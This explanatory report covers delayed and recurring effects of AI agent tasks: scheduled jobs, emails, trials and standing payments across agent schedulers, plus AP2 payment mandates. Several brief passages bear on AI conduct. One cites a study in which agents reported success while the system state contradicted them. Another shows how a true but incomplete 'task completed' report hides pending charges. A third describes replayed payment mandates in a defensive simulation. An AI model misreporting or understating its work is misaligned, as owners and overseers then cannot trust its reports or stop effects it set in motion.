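# Delayed and recurring effects of AI agent tasks, and how records can capture them

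## What can an agent's task set in motion for later?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by using tools, for example to open web pages, run commands, send email or fill in forms. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for systems that plan and act over several rounds towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent changes things outside the conversation, and some of those changes happen long after the agent has stopped working.

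Scheduled emails, timed posts, free trials and standing bank payments all existed before AI agents, but the user sees less of the setup when an agent does it. Someone who schedules an email themselves picks the date and presses the button, so they have seen at least once what will happen and where. With an agent, the user asks for a result and gets back a short confirmation.

Take an invented case, with dates, prices and numbers that are fictional and serve only as illustration. On Monday 7 December 2026, at 10:00 UTC, the owner of a small shop asks an agent to set up the launch of a customer newsletter. The agent works until 10:40 and closes with the words "task completed". By then it has left five things waiting:

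- an email to 1,200 customers, due on Thursday 10 December at 09:00;
- a post on the shop's social media account, due at the same hour;
- a cron job on the shop's server that sends a report at 06:00 every weekday, with no end date (cron is the standard program for running commands on a timetable on Unix-like computers);
- a 14-day free trial of a design tool, which becomes a subscription at $49 a month on 21 December;
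- a standing order, which is an instruction to a bank to pay a fixed amount at regular dates, for $300 on the first of each month from January.

### Effects, triggers and holders

The agent's session runs from the owner's request at 10:00 to the final report at 10:40. An effect is a change outside the agent's own reasoning, such as a sent message, a payment, or an altered file or setting. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), a proposal for insuring agents one action at a time, uses a similar definition. It counts payments, orders, database writes and emails, but not internal reasoning. It also requires that the agent be unable to undo the change by itself, immediately and for free. Taken literally, that condition excludes the newsletter email until Thursday morning, because the agent could withdraw it for free before then.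 The condition fits delayed effects badly, because knowing about the email is most useful while somebody can still withdraw it. This report therefore counts reversible changes as effects too.

A pending effect is one that the agent has set up but that has not happened yet. A recurring effect repeats on a schedule until something stops it. Each has a trigger, which is the time, event or missed deadline that makes it happen. Each also has a holder, which is the system that keeps the trigger and will carry out the effect. For the newsletter email, the trigger is 09:00 on Thursday and the holder is the mail provider. If the owner deleted the agent at 10:41, the mail provider would still send the email. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) states that stopping an agent does not necessarily stop the activities it has set in motion.

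A pending effect is armed when it is set up, and it fires when its holder carries it out. Both terms come from people who write schedulers. Nous Research's *Cron Internals*, the documentation of the scheduler in the company's Hermes agent, describes a hosted service that arms one timer for a job's next run, wakes the agent's software when the timer fires, and arms another if the job repeats. The agent's software need not be running between arming and firing.

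*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists things that a single task can create, including remote subtasks, queue entries, scheduled jobs, webhooks (addresses that a system calls to notify another system of an event), delegated credentials and reservations.

### The stages of a pending effect

| Stage | What is the case |
|---|---|
| Armed | The holder has accepted the instruction and the trigger has not yet occurred |
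| Due | The trigger has occurred and the holder has not yet acted on it |
| Fired | The holder has carried out the effect |
| Cancelled | Somebody withdrew the effect before it fired |
| Expired | The effect lapsed under a time limit, and nobody withdrew it |
| Unknown | The available evidence does not settle whether the effect fired |

A recurring effect returns to the armed stage after each firing. The Hermes scheduler sets a repeating job back to "scheduled" after every run, unless the job has used up its repeat count, if it has one. The due stage is usually short but not instant. For example, Google warns Gmail users that a scheduled message may go out a few minutes after the chosen time.

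Cancelling a scheduled action can leave part of it in place. According to Google's *Schedule emails to send*, a cancelled message becomes a draft, which anyone with access to the account can still send. Pausing stops even less, since a paused task can be resumed. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, users can pause or delete a task, but deleting a task's conversation only pauses the task. In Hermes, a repeating job that came due during a pause may run once as soon as the user resumes it.

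A scheduled task expires only if the system holding it applies a time limit. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a repeating task scheduled inside a session fires one last time seven days after its creation and then deletes itself. Cron has no such rule, so the shop's report job will never expire.

Software does end up in the unknown stage, though a scheme like this could easily leave it out. If the process sending a job's output dies partway through, the Hermes scheduler marks that delivery "unknown" and does not retry. The job's own status then reads "delivery failed", and only a detail field records the uncertainty, so a person who looks only at the status will think the delivery failed when it may have succeeded. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging channels, memory, tools and a scheduler, has a similar rule for one-off jobs, described in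 *How automations work*. If a run breaks off after the software has logged an attempt to deliver, the job stays disabled with its delivery marked "Unknown", even when the process stopped before it sent anything. OpenClaw advises checking with the recipient before trying again.

### What makes the effect happen

The simplest trigger is a date and time. The newsletter email and the post each go out once, on Thursday at 09:00. Software often deletes one-off jobs afterwards. Claude Code's one-time reminders delete themselves after running, and OpenClaw removes a one-off job once it has succeeded, unless the user asks to keep it, but retains a separate history of runs. Someone who checks the list of current jobs on Friday may therefore find it as empty as it was before the agent started.

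Repeating triggers have no such natural end. The cron line for the shop's report is `0 6 * * 1-5`, which means minute 0, hour 6, any day of the month, any month, Monday to Friday. Standard cron notation has only those five fields, so it can't specify an end date. ChatGPT's repeating tasks can be set to "Never end". *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit*, a blog post on tianpan.co, describes a hypothetical user who asks for a reminder every Tuesday to check a software integration. Six months later the user has changed teams and the integration is obsolete, but the job is still sending reminders to an archived chat channel. The example isn't evidence of how often this happens, but the post's explanation is plausible. People who want something weekly expect it to stay useful, and if an agent asks when it should stop, they tend to answer that it can just keep running.

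The standing order has the same shape as the cron job, with money in place of a report. (The phrase has a second meaning in this field: in OpenClaw's *Automations*, "standing orders" are the operating authority under which a scheduled run acts, and no bank is involved.)

With the free trial, the agent asked only for 14 days of free use, but the merchant's terms add a $49 charge on 21 December unless somebody cancels first. Inaction can trigger effects outside commerce too. Lu describes a program that starts a task if it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so switching the agent off triggers the task. Users can also set up a recurring task without realizing it. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may create a weekly update task, and OpenAI has a help entry for users who wonder why they are receiving an update they did not create.

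An agent can also schedule itself. Shapira and colleagues, who let twenty researchers probe a group of OpenClaw agents for two weeks, describe two ways this works. "Heartbeats" wake the agent at a fixed interval, every 30 minutes by default, to go through a checklist. Cron jobs start it at specific times, for example to send a briefing every morning at seven. *ReLiveGym* (2026) is a test environment in which long-lived agents work through weeks of replayed events. In one set-up, the agent can create, change and delete its own one-time and repeating triggers, and can add a note to each on its purpose.

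An agent's own next run differs from other delayed effects because its content is still open when it is set up. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, separates a scheduled message, whose time, text and channel are all fixed beforehand, from a scheduled agent run, for which only the prompt is fixed. Anyone can read a newsletter email on Monday and know what customers will get on Thursday, but that isn't possible with an instruction such as "on Thursday, write to the customers about the launch". In Hermes even the destination can be open, because the scheduler looks up the delivery address when the job fires. In *Synergy* (2026), another agent design, a scheduled item becomes a full session when its time comes, with its own trace and outputs, and it can deliver its results silently. Such a session could in principle set up further effects, which the original session's report could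 not have listed.

Most of these cases run at scheduled times, but an event can also start a task. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* lists five kinds of schedule: a set time, a fixed interval, a cron expression, the completion of a watched command, and lines of output from a program that keeps running. ChatGPT tasks can respond to a new email or to activity in the workplace chat service Slack or the code-hosting site GitHub, up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day across a user's event-triggered tasks. When a task waits for an event, a record can include the condition that will trigger it but not the date it will run.

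An armed effect may fail to fire. In the two-week study by Shapira and colleagues, heartbeats and cron jobs were buggy and scheduled tasks often did not run, so a human had to notice and restart them. An OpenClaw upgrade during the study fixed part of this, so the failure rate of early 2026 is a poor guide to later versions. The failures still show that calling an effect "armed" describes the holder's instructions and does not predict that the effect will happen.

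### Who keeps the trigger

The second way to sort pending effects is by holder. This matters because anyone who wants to see or cancel an effect has to go to its holder's list, and there are broadly three places to look.

The first is the agent's own software. OpenClaw's schedules run inside its "Gateway", a long-running process separate from the language model, and they survive a restart because the software stores them in a database. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks*, written for developers who build agents on the company's network, says that scheduled tasks also survive restarts there and can do whatever a user's message can, including sending emails. Claude Code has three schedulers with different lifespans. According to Anthropic, one needs the user's machine on and the session open, another needs only the machine on, and a third runs in Anthropic's cloud and needs neither. Shutting the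 laptop therefore pauses only the first two.

The second place is the operating system of the user's own machine. The shop's report job is a line in the server's cron table. An agent wrote the line, but cron runs it independently of the agent, so removing the agent's software does not remove the line.

Third parties such as mail providers, social networks, merchants and banks handle everything else, each with its own rules about lateness, time zones and cancellation. Gmail, for example, holds up to 100 scheduled emails and sends each according to the time zone in which the user scheduled it.

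The categories overlap a little. For example, Claude Code's desktop schedules run on the user's machine but belong to the agent's software. Items in the same category under one sorting can also fall into different categories under the other, as with the newsletter.

| Pending effect | Trigger | Holder | First firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to 1,200 customers | Set time, once | Mail provider | Thursday 10 December, 09:00 |
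| Social media post | Set time, once | Social network | Thursday 10 December, 09:00 |
| Weekday report | Repeating, no end date | The shop's server | Tuesday 8 December, 06:00 |
| Trial that becomes $49 a month | Nobody cancels; then repeating | Merchant | 21 December |
| Standing order for $300 | Repeating, no end date | Bank | 1 January 2027 |

None of the five is in the agent's own scheduler, so if the owner opens the agent's list of scheduled jobs on Monday afternoon, it is empty, even though five holders have instructions to act.

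### "Task completed" at 10:40

The agent's closing report is true. The owner asked it to set up a launch, every holder accepted its instruction, and the agent has nothing left to do. Shapira and colleagues document a cruder failure, in which agents reported success while the state of the system contradicted them. A check would expose that kind of false report, but in the shop's case a check at 10:40 would confirm every point.

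The message "task completed" still misleads, because only the session is complete and the owner cares about the launch. At 10:40 no customer has received an email and no money has moved. The owner may wrongly conclude that the newsletter is out or that nothing more needs attention. If the owner spots a wrong price in the text on Wednesday, there is time to fix it, provided the owner knows that the email is waiting at the mail provider and will leave at 09:00 the next day. If the owner drops the newsletter in February, the email and the post will already have gone out, but the server will still send its report every weekday, the merchant will still charge for the design tool and the bank will still pay out $300 a month. The owner has to stop these in three separate places, which "task completed" doesn't identify.

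A fuller closing message would help only if the agent included the effects still to come. The owner can tell from "Scheduled the email for Thursday" that the email hasn't gone out yet, but "Signed up for a free trial" is just as accurate and leaves out the charge when the trial ends.

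## How do agents' scheduled jobs, emails and posts run after the session?

The server's report is the first of the shop's five pending effects to run, at 06:00 on Tuesday. Once a minute, cron compares its table of jobs with the clock and starts every command whose schedule matches. The table lists each job's schedule and command but not the agent or request behind it, so cron runs the command exactly as if the owner had typed the line.

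### Reading the cron line

The five fields in the shop's line, `0 6 * * 1-5`, have a fixed order, and each has its own range of allowed values.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Minute (0–59) | `0` | On the hour |
| Hour (0–23) | `6` | Six in the morning |
| Day of the month (1–31) | `*` | Any |
| Month (1–12) | `*` | Any |
| Day of the week (0–7, where 0 and 7 both mean Sunday) | `1-5` | Monday to Friday |

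A field can also contain a list, such as `1,15,30`, or a step, such as `*/15`, which in the minute field means every fifteen minutes. The agent wrote the line after 06:00 on Monday, so the first match is on Tuesday. Friday 25 December also matches, because the notation cannot exclude public holidays.

A cron job normally runs only when every field in its schedule matches, but if the schedule restricts both day of the month and day of the week, a date qualifies when either one matches. OpenClaw gives the example `0 9 15 * 1`, which runs at 09:00 on every 15th and every Monday, five or six times a month, though someone who writes it probably wants it to run only when the 15th is a Monday. If the shop's owner had asked for a report on the first of each month, weekdays only, and the agent had written `0 6 1 * 1-5`, the report would go out every weekday and also on any first that fell on a weekend.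 Claude Code follows the same rule.

Users who schedule through an agent may never see the cron expression. Claude Code lets them type an interval such as "every 2 hours" and converts it to cron notation. According to Anthropic, it rounds intervals that don't fit the notation, such as 7 or 90 minutes, to the nearest one that does, and tells the user what it picked. A user who misses that message will have the wrong idea of when the job runs.

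### Which six o'clock?

The cron line gives an hour but no time zone, and cron normally uses the server's. If the shop is in London and its server is set to UTC, the report arrives at six all winter and at seven from Monday 29 March 2027, because British clocks go forward the day before.

Agent schedulers choose time zones by different rules. Claude Code reads cron expressions in the user's local time zone. In OpenClaw, a cron expression without a time zone follows the clock of the machine that runs the Gateway, while a one-time timestamp without a time zone is read as UTC. If that machine is set to New York time and an agent schedules a daily job for 09:00 and a one-time job for 09:00 on 10 December, both without a time zone, the daily job would run at 9 a.m. New York time and the one-time job at 4 a.m.

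In Hermes, a job runs in the time zone from the user's settings unless it has its own. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* gives the example of a market update that runs at 09:00 New York time. A user in London gets it at 14:00, or at 13:00 in the week when Britain has left summer time but the United States has not. A record of the job as "14:00, London" would be an hour off that week.

Time zone mistakes can also cause runs to be missed entirely. Hermes has a repair routine for jobs whose user moves to another time zone. Nous Research explains that if the scheduler applied this routine to a job with its own time zone, the routine could mistake a due run for a future one and move on to the next slot. The job would never run, and no error would appear. The scheduler therefore skips the routine for such jobs.

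Clock changes create a smaller problem. In London, 01:30 doesn't occur on the day the clocks go forward in spring, and it occurs twice on the day they go back in autumn. According to the release notes for OpenClaw *v2026.8.1*, which reworked scheduling, OpenClaw skips local times that don't occur and uses the first of two identical ones. A daily 01:30 job in London therefore misses one day each spring and runs only once on the day the clocks go back.

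Some makers also shift run times on purpose, so that thousands of jobs don't reach their servers in the same second. In Anthropic's current rules for tasks inside a Claude Code session, a repeating task can start late by up to half the time between runs, capped at 30 minutes. Tasks that run every five minutes are exempt. The weekday report would start between 06:00 and 06:30. One-time tasks set for the hour or half hour can run up to 90 seconds early, so an owner who tries to cancel a 09:00 task at 08:59 could be too late. OpenClaw delays hourly jobs by up to five minutes unless the user asks for exact timing.

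### Missed runs and double runs

A trigger can come due while the machine holding it is off. Standard cron does not run missed jobs later, so if the server is down at 06:00 on Wednesday, when a report is due, there is no report that day.

Agent schedulers often run a missed task once, but the conditions vary a lot. If Claude is busy when a session task comes due, the task runs once when Claude is free, however many intervals have passed. If the user closes the session and resumes it later, Claude does not run the tasks missed in between. For Claude Code's desktop tasks, the app checks the past seven days for missed runs when the computer wakes, and starts one catch-up run for the most recent. A task scheduled for 09:00 may therefore run at 23:00, so Anthropic suggests adding a condition to the prompt, such as skipping the work after 17:00.

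Hermes lets a job start late by up to half its period, with a minimum limit of two minutes and a maximum of two hours. A daily report due at 06:00 can therefore start as late as 08:00. Nous Research's documents disagree about what happens after that limit. According to the user guide, a missed run can start late only within the limit. According to the developers' description of the scheduler, the job runs once for the whole backlog unless the operator has turned that off.

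Hermes and OpenClaw differ most in how they handle missed one-time jobs. Nous Research states that Hermes permanently drops a one-time job that is more than two minutes late. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* says that its scheduler still catches up on missed one-time jobs, even if the user has told it to skip missed repeating jobs. If the agent had put Thursday's email into its own scheduler and the machine had been off from 08:55 to 09:05, OpenClaw would have sent the email late and Hermes would not have sent it.

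Double runs have another cause. A scheduler has to run the job and also write down that it ran, and the machine can crash between the two. If it makes the note afterwards, a crash leads to a second run at restart. If it makes the note beforehand, a crash can lose the run. Hermes makes the note beforehand, in these steps:

1. Every 60 seconds the scheduler takes a lock, so that two checks can't overlap, and loads the stored jobs.
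2. It looks for jobs that are due and checks its log of past runs. If the log shows a completed run for that exact slot, the job does not run again.
3. It moves the job's next run time forward and marks the slot that it is about to use.
4. It claims the run. The claim lasts 300 seconds, and the running process renews it every 60.
5. It starts a new agent session with the stored prompt, queues the result for delivery and returns the job to "scheduled".

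Once a process claims a scheduled run, that run may have changed something outside the system. If the process dies before the claim, a later check restores the missed slot once. If it dies during the run, the scheduler does not retry, and the interrupted run is left for a person to review. This method accepts some lost runs to avoid repeating any. It therefore suits a newsletter, where sending a duplicate is worse than missing an issue, more than a backup, where a missed run is worse than a repeated one.

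OpenClaw's log of delivery attempts covers only messages. OpenClaw warns that it does not guarantee that commands, scripts or other tools take effect exactly once. For example, a one-time job might order printed flyers and then message the owner. If the Gateway crashes between the two steps, the log shows that delivery never began, so the job is eligible to run again and may order the flyers a second time.

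People can also cause double runs. In Hermes, a manual run happens in addition to the scheduled one, so an owner who tests a job that emails customers should expect them to get two emails.

### How the agent products compare

Products from four makers differ in what happens to a job after the session ends. Most of this comparison comes from the makers' documentation as of late 2026, but the report that ChatGPT may pause repeating tasks automatically comes from SQ Magazine, a technology news site.

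| Scheduler | Does a job survive the session? | When does it expire? | Where can people list it? | What follows a failure or a missed run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, inside a session | Only if the user resumes the session or moves it to the background | Repeating tasks after seven days | In the session, by asking Claude | No make-up for runs missed while the session was closed |
| Claude Code, desktop | Yes, but it runs only with the app open and the computer awake | No seven-day limit | On the app's Scheduled page | One catch-up run; skipped runs appear with a reason |
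| OpenClaw | Yes, while the Gateway runs | No fixed period | In the control panel, on the command line or by asking the agent | Retries at growing intervals, then a stop after ten failed runs in a row |
| Hermes | Yes, while its gateway runs or through a hosted timer | When its repeat count runs out, if it has one | On the command line or by asking the agent | Interrupted runs wait for review |
| ChatGPT | Yes, on OpenAI's servers | Never, if the user chooses "Never end" | In the Scheduled tab | Automatic pause in some cases |

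According to Anthropic, Claude Code allows up to 50 scheduled jobs per session, and they expire after seven days. Older expiry figures are still in circulation. A third-party account of the program's source code gives the same maximum but an expiry of 30 days, and the developer blog paulund gave three days when the feature first appeared. The blog also reported that tasks vanished when the user closed the terminal. Claude Code now restores most unexpired tasks when the user resumes the session, but not loops in which Claude sets its own pace.

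In some configurations, Claude Code also saves a task to a file in the project folder if the user asks to keep it across sessions. The task runs only in the folder where the user created it. If someone copies the file to another folder, sessions there list the task but never run it. Users can create Claude Code's cloud tasks on the web, in the desktop app or on the command line, and each task appears in all three places because Anthropic keeps them in one account. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, these tasks run without permission prompts, at most once an hour.

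According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the heartbeat that woke the agent every 30 minutes during the study by Shapira and colleagues is now an ordinary job named "Proactive check". It still runs every 30 minutes by default, and the user can edit, disable or delete it. Explicit setup creates it once, so a new user may have a job running 48 times a day before giving the agent any tasks.

OpenClaw also has a task list, whose entries OpenClaw's *Background tasks* describes as "records, not schedulers". They cover work that has started or entered the queue, so a job scheduled for Thursday does not appear there on Monday. The list of automations shows future jobs, but by default it leaves out disabled ones. The version that the agent sees also omits what each job will do, so the agent has to open a job to read its instructions. OpenClaw keeps run history for only seven days, so for most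 of the month the only history of a monthly job is the time and status of its last run.

OpenClaw's rule that stops a job after ten failures counts only runs that fail to execute. If a job runs correctly but its message can't reach anyone, the count doesn't change. The rule would never switch off the weekly reminder to an archived chat channel in the tianpan.co example.

ChatGPT limits how many tasks can be active, not how long they last. OpenAI allows 3 active tasks on the Free and Go plans, 5 on Plus, 10 on Business and Edu, and 15 on Pro and Enterprise. The tasks run whether or not the user is online, though Zapier, an automation company, found the feature "pretty glitchy" in its test. The Scheduled tab shows active and paused tasks with their next run and their history. In organisations, others may also have access to this information, because OpenAI includes scheduled tasks in the interface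 that enterprise customers use to collect compliance data.

### Emails and posts that the provider sends

The mail provider handles the newsletter's timing, so the agent needs none of these schedulers. On Monday the agent gave the provider a finished message, 1,200 recipients and a send time. The provider stored all three and will send the message from the shop's account on Thursday at 09:00, without any model running. The social network holds the post in the same way. Each provider's rules determine the timing, such as Gmail's leeway of a few minutes, and the safeguards in the agent's software against late or double runs don't apply.

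A scheduled email is the easiest kind of pending effect to check because its text is already final, but only what the provider has stored is fixed. If the email links to a price list, customers will see Thursday's prices. If the provider stored the name of a mailing list instead of 1,200 addresses, someone who signs up on Wednesday will get the email too.

### Fixed content and stored instructions

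The agent could have met the same request by giving its own scheduler an instruction to write to the customers on Thursday. "The newsletter is scheduled for Thursday at 09:00" would be a fair summary either way, but with a stored instruction, no email exists until a model writes it on Thursday.

Fixed commands fall between the two. The server's report runs the same program every weekday, and its figures change with the shop's sales. Hermes can run this kind of job without a model. A script runs on schedule, and the scheduler delivers its output word for word. The owner can't know next Tuesday's figures, but can read the script and know what sort of message it produces. The owner can be much less sure what a prompt will produce, because a model can carry out the same instruction in many ways, including some the owner would not have approved.

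Several things can change between arming and firing, even if nobody touches the job:

- **The model.** Unless the user ties a Hermes job to a particular model, it runs on whatever model the settings name at that moment. Nous Research notes that when the user changes the main model, such jobs follow, unless there is a separate default for scheduled jobs.
- **The instructions.** Claude Code's desktop tasks keep their prompt in a file on disk, and an edit to the file takes effect at the next run. Hermes jobs can load "skills", which are separate files of instructions, and the scheduler reads them when the job fires.
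- **The material.** By default a desktop task works on the project folder as it stands at that moment, including changes that nobody has finished. A task that summarises new email depends on who has written since the last run.

A scheduled job may run without access to the conversation in which the user set it up. Hermes starts every run in a new session, where the agent can't see that conversation or ask a question. Suppose an email is scheduled for Thursday, and on Monday the user said, "Don't mention the discount yet." If the agent left that instruction out of the stored prompt and did not save it to its long-term memory, the model would not have it when writing the email.

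Some jobs have no fixed schedule. When a user starts a loop in Claude Code without an interval, Claude chooses a delay of between one minute and one hour after each run, based on what it found. OpenClaw lets a job propose the time of its next check within limits the user sets. A list of such jobs can show at most the next run of each, because later run times have not been chosen yet.

On Monday, the owner can know the prompt, the tools the job may use and, usually, where the output goes. By default, Hermes prevents a scheduled run from creating, editing or removing other jobs, but this rule covers only Hermes's own job table. A run with browser access could still schedule an email with the mail provider, and the table would not show it.

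When a user has asked for much the same job several times, OpenClaw's agent offers to schedule it, restates the schedule and task in a plain sentence, and creates the job only after the user agrees. It then runs the job once as a test, delivering the result to the same conversation, and removes the job if the test fails. OpenClaw describes what the user approves as "exactly what the schedule will produce". That is true of a job that sends fixed text, but overstated for a job that runs a prompt, because the model writes a new answer each time from new material. A test on Monday would show the user the tone, length and destination of Thursday's email, but the model could still put a wrong price in it.

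## How do trials, subscriptions and standing payments go on charging?

Two of the shop's five pending effects, the $49 design tool subscription and the $300 standing order, move money without anyone making a new decision. They differ in who starts each payment, which determines where the owner has to go to stop it.

### Who starts the payment

With a standing order, the payer's bank starts each payment. The payee can't raise the amount or bring the date forward, and the owner can end the payments by cancelling at the bank. Many banks accept an end date or a fixed number of payments, but the agent set neither. The first payment is set for Friday 1 January 2027, a public holiday in many countries. Banks commonly move such payments to the next working day, so it may not leave until Monday 4 January.

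With a direct debit, the payer authorises the payee once, and the payee then starts each payment and collects whatever is due, within the scheme's rules. (Banks call this authorisation a "mandate" too, but in this report the word means a permission for an agent to pay.) If the shop had paid for the design tool by direct debit, the merchant could raise the price to $59 and collect the new amount without the shop doing anything. The owner could usually cancel the authorisation at the bank, but the merchant's billing system would still list an active subscription, so the owner would have to cancel there as well.

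The design tool's merchant charges a stored card. *Recurring Payments*, a guide for merchants by the payment company MoneyHash, describes two kinds of transaction. In the customer-initiated transaction, the customer enters a card and agrees to let the merchant store it. Every later charge is a merchant-initiated transaction, which the merchant's server starts without the customer, who doesn't see a 3D Secure prompt (a bank's request to confirm an online payment). Some of these charges follow a fixed schedule, while others depend on use, such as a top-up when a balance runs low, so no one can record their dates in advance.

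| | Standing order | Direct debit | Stored card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the trigger | The payer's bank | The payee | The merchant |
| Who sets the amount | The payer | The payee | The merchant, under its terms |
| Where to cancel | At the bank | At the payee and at the bank | At the merchant |
| What the payer's bank can show beforehand | The next date and amount | The authorisation, often without the next amount | Usually nothing |

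If a customer subscribes through an app store, the store usually initiates the recurring charges, and the customer has to cancel in the store account. Deleting the app does not cancel the subscription.

### Why a blocked card does not end the subscription

Suppose the owner notices the trial on 19 December, can't find the login the agent created, and asks the bank to block the card. The bank does so and sends a new one. The subscription is an agreement between the shop and the merchant, and the card was only a way to pay, so the merchant's billing system still has a charge due on the 21st.

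That charge may go through anyway. Visa and Mastercard run services that pass the details of a replacement card to merchants who stored the old one. Many merchants also store a network token, a substitute number from the card network that can keep working when the card changes. Purchases through agents use these tokens too. OpenAI's *Key concepts*, part of its documentation for merchants, states that eligible cards will be upgraded by "network tokenization". This helps customers keep subscriptions they want, but someone who replaced a card to end a subscription may still be charged.

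If the charge fails, the merchant's software will typically try again over the following days, and the merchant may then suspend the account. The shop may still owe the $49, depending on the contract and the law. The same applies if the bank blocks only this merchant or if the agent signed up with a single-use card. The payment fails, but the subscription exists until somebody cancels it or the merchant closes the account.

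### From sign-up to the first charge

Suppose the agent signed up for the trial at 10:25 on 7 December. A typical trial would then proceed as follows:

1. At 10:25 the agent enters the shop's card details and accepts the merchant's terms. The merchant's payment processor checks that the card is valid, often with a charge of zero or a small temporary one, and stores a token for it.
2. Until 21 December the merchant's billing system lists the shop as a trial customer, with a date for the first charge. The bank has at most a trace of the card check.
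3. On 21 December the trial converts. The billing system changes the account from trial to paid and charges $49 to the stored card.
4. On 21 January the system charges $49 again, and it repeats this every month until somebody cancels or the merchant ends the service.

The cancel-by time falls between the second and third steps, but "a 14-day free trial" leaves the exact time unclear. The merchant may count 14 full days, which lets the owner cancel until 10:25 UTC on Monday 21 December, or convert all trials at midnight local time, which for a company in California is 08:00 UTC that morning. Some terms require cancellation at least 24 hours before the trial ends, which would make the deadline 10:25 UTC on Sunday 20 December. An owner who remembers only "the 21st" and cancels that afternoon is too late under all three rules. After the first charge, each renewal has its own cancel-by time, and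 cancelling stops the next charge but may not refund the last one.

A merchant gets its authority to keep charging a stored card at a single moment, when the customer is present and agrees. In the shop's case, the agent was present instead of the owner. The owner may not have seen the form showing the $49 price, and no later charge will show a form. If the bank sent a 3D Secure prompt at sign-up, the owner may have approved a $0 card check on a phone without learning the monthly price.

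Google has extended the programming interface through which merchants accept Google Pay so that they can declare the charges they plan to make later, which could make those charges easier to see. For a subscription, the merchant can state an introductory period, how often it will bill, whether the amount is fixed or variable, and how long the charges will last. The interface previously served mainly immediate purchases and could not fully express these plans. For the design tool, the declaration would contain 14 free days, then $49 a month with no end, and an agent with access to it could report the December charge to the owner at 10:40. The merchant would still set the terms, so the owner would know about the charge but would not have limited it.

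### Mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) starts from the customer's limits. Google announced this open standard in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that the protocol is needed because today's payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website, which isn't the case when an agent pays.

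In AP2, a mandate is a signed statement of what the agent may do. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, defines two types. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and the merchant verifies it. A Payment Mandate covers how the agent pays. The merchant's payment processor, the credential provider (the company that supplies the card details or token) and any card network involved verify the Payment Mandate.

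Both types can be open or closed. An open mandate contains conditions, such as a maximum price, for a purchase that the agent has yet to find. A closed mandate covers one finished checkout with one merchant and one amount. If the customer is present, they approve the closed mandates directly. If not, the process has more steps:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates, and a "trusted surface" shows them to the customer for approval. This is a screen whose software may not use a language model, so that the agent can't misdescribe what the customer is signing.
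2. The agent finds a product, and the merchant signs the details of the checkout.
3. The agent signs closed mandates with its own key. The closed Payment Mandate contains a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the merchant's signed checkout, which ties the payment to that purchase.
4. The agent presents the open and closed mandates together. Each verifier runs ordinary code to check that the closed mandate satisfies the conditions in the open one, and refuses if it doesn't.

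AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists eight kinds of condition, which the specification calls constraints. Five of them matter most for repeated payments. If the owner wanted the agent to pay for the design tool for a year, they could look like this:

| Constraint | What it limits | Value for the design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed payee | Which merchants the agent may pay | The design tool's merchant |
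| Amount range | The size of each payment | At most $49 |
| Agent recurrence | How often the agent may reuse the mandate, and optionally how many times | Monthly, at most 12 times |
| Budget | The total across all payments | $588 |
| Execution date | The earliest and latest payment dates | 21 December 2026 to 21 November 2027 |

The remaining three restrict the payment instrument, restrict the company that initiates a bank payment, and tie the Payment Mandate to its Checkout Mandate.

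An amount range limits each payment and a budget limits the total, so an amount range can catch a price rise sooner. Suppose the price rises to $59 before the first payment. With the $49 maximum, the verifier refuses the first payment. With only the $588 budget, it allows nine payments, totaling $531, and refuses the tenth because it would bring the total to $590. A maximum number of payments would not catch the price rise.

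The specification leaves some of these limits imprecise. The number of payments is optional, so a monthly permission without it continues until another limit or the mandate's expiry stops it. If a maximum number is set, it must be greater than or equal to the "current occurrences". A maximum of 12 therefore allows 12 payments if that count includes the payment under review, but 13 if it includes only earlier ones. The specification also requires payments to be far enough apart to match the frequency, but it does not define a month. A verifier that counts 30 days would refuse a payment on 21 March after one on 21 February. The amount range calls for whole cents, yet its own example uses 100.50, and the example for the budget is 1000.00. A developer who got the unit wrong could set a cap a hundred times too high or too low.

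Version 0.2 also handles repeated payments better than repeated purchases. An agent can reuse a Payment Mandate under the recurrence constraint, but the Checkout Mandate has constraints only for merchants and items, and the item check does not support spreading one open mandate over several checkouts. AP2 leaves that to future extensions because of the risk of duplicate orders. The core specification forbids an agent from presenting open mandates again unless the verifier rejected the previous attempt, so that the agent can't approve several purchases with one permission. The recurrence constraint is presumably meant as an exception, but the core text does not mention one. A developer building monthly purchases would have to decide how to authorize the second month's checkout.

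AP2 recommends giving a mandate the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and the mandates in its examples last one hour. But a mandate for twelve monthly payments has to last at least eleven months from the first payment, and the agent's key can be used for payments throughout that time.

### Who counts the payments

A signature proves that the owner agreed to a budget of $588, but enforcing that budget requires adding up the payments. AP2's rules for budgets and recurrence therefore require the verifier to track earlier uses of the mandate. Farigate, a small vendor whose software checks agents' payment requests, says that its gate records AP2's budget and recurrence constraints as evidence but that enforcing them is still on its roadmap. If such a gate were the only check, a thirteenth payment that broke the limit would be recorded but not stopped.

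A valid mandate may also reach a merchant more than once, because agents retry failed requests and run tasks in parallel. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) compares two verifiers in a simulation. The first checked only the signature and the expiry time, and it let every replayed or redirected mandate through. The second also recorded each use and checked that the mandate belonged to the task and merchant at hand. It stopped all the attacks and took about 3.8 milliseconds per check at 10,000 transactions a second. The first result follows from the set-up, because that verifier had no way to detect a repeat, but it does show that a signature alone can't prevent reuse. The paper may describe AP2 before version 0.2, which tells agents not to present open mandates again after a success. That rule applies to the shopping agent,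 which the same specification treats as a potential attacker.

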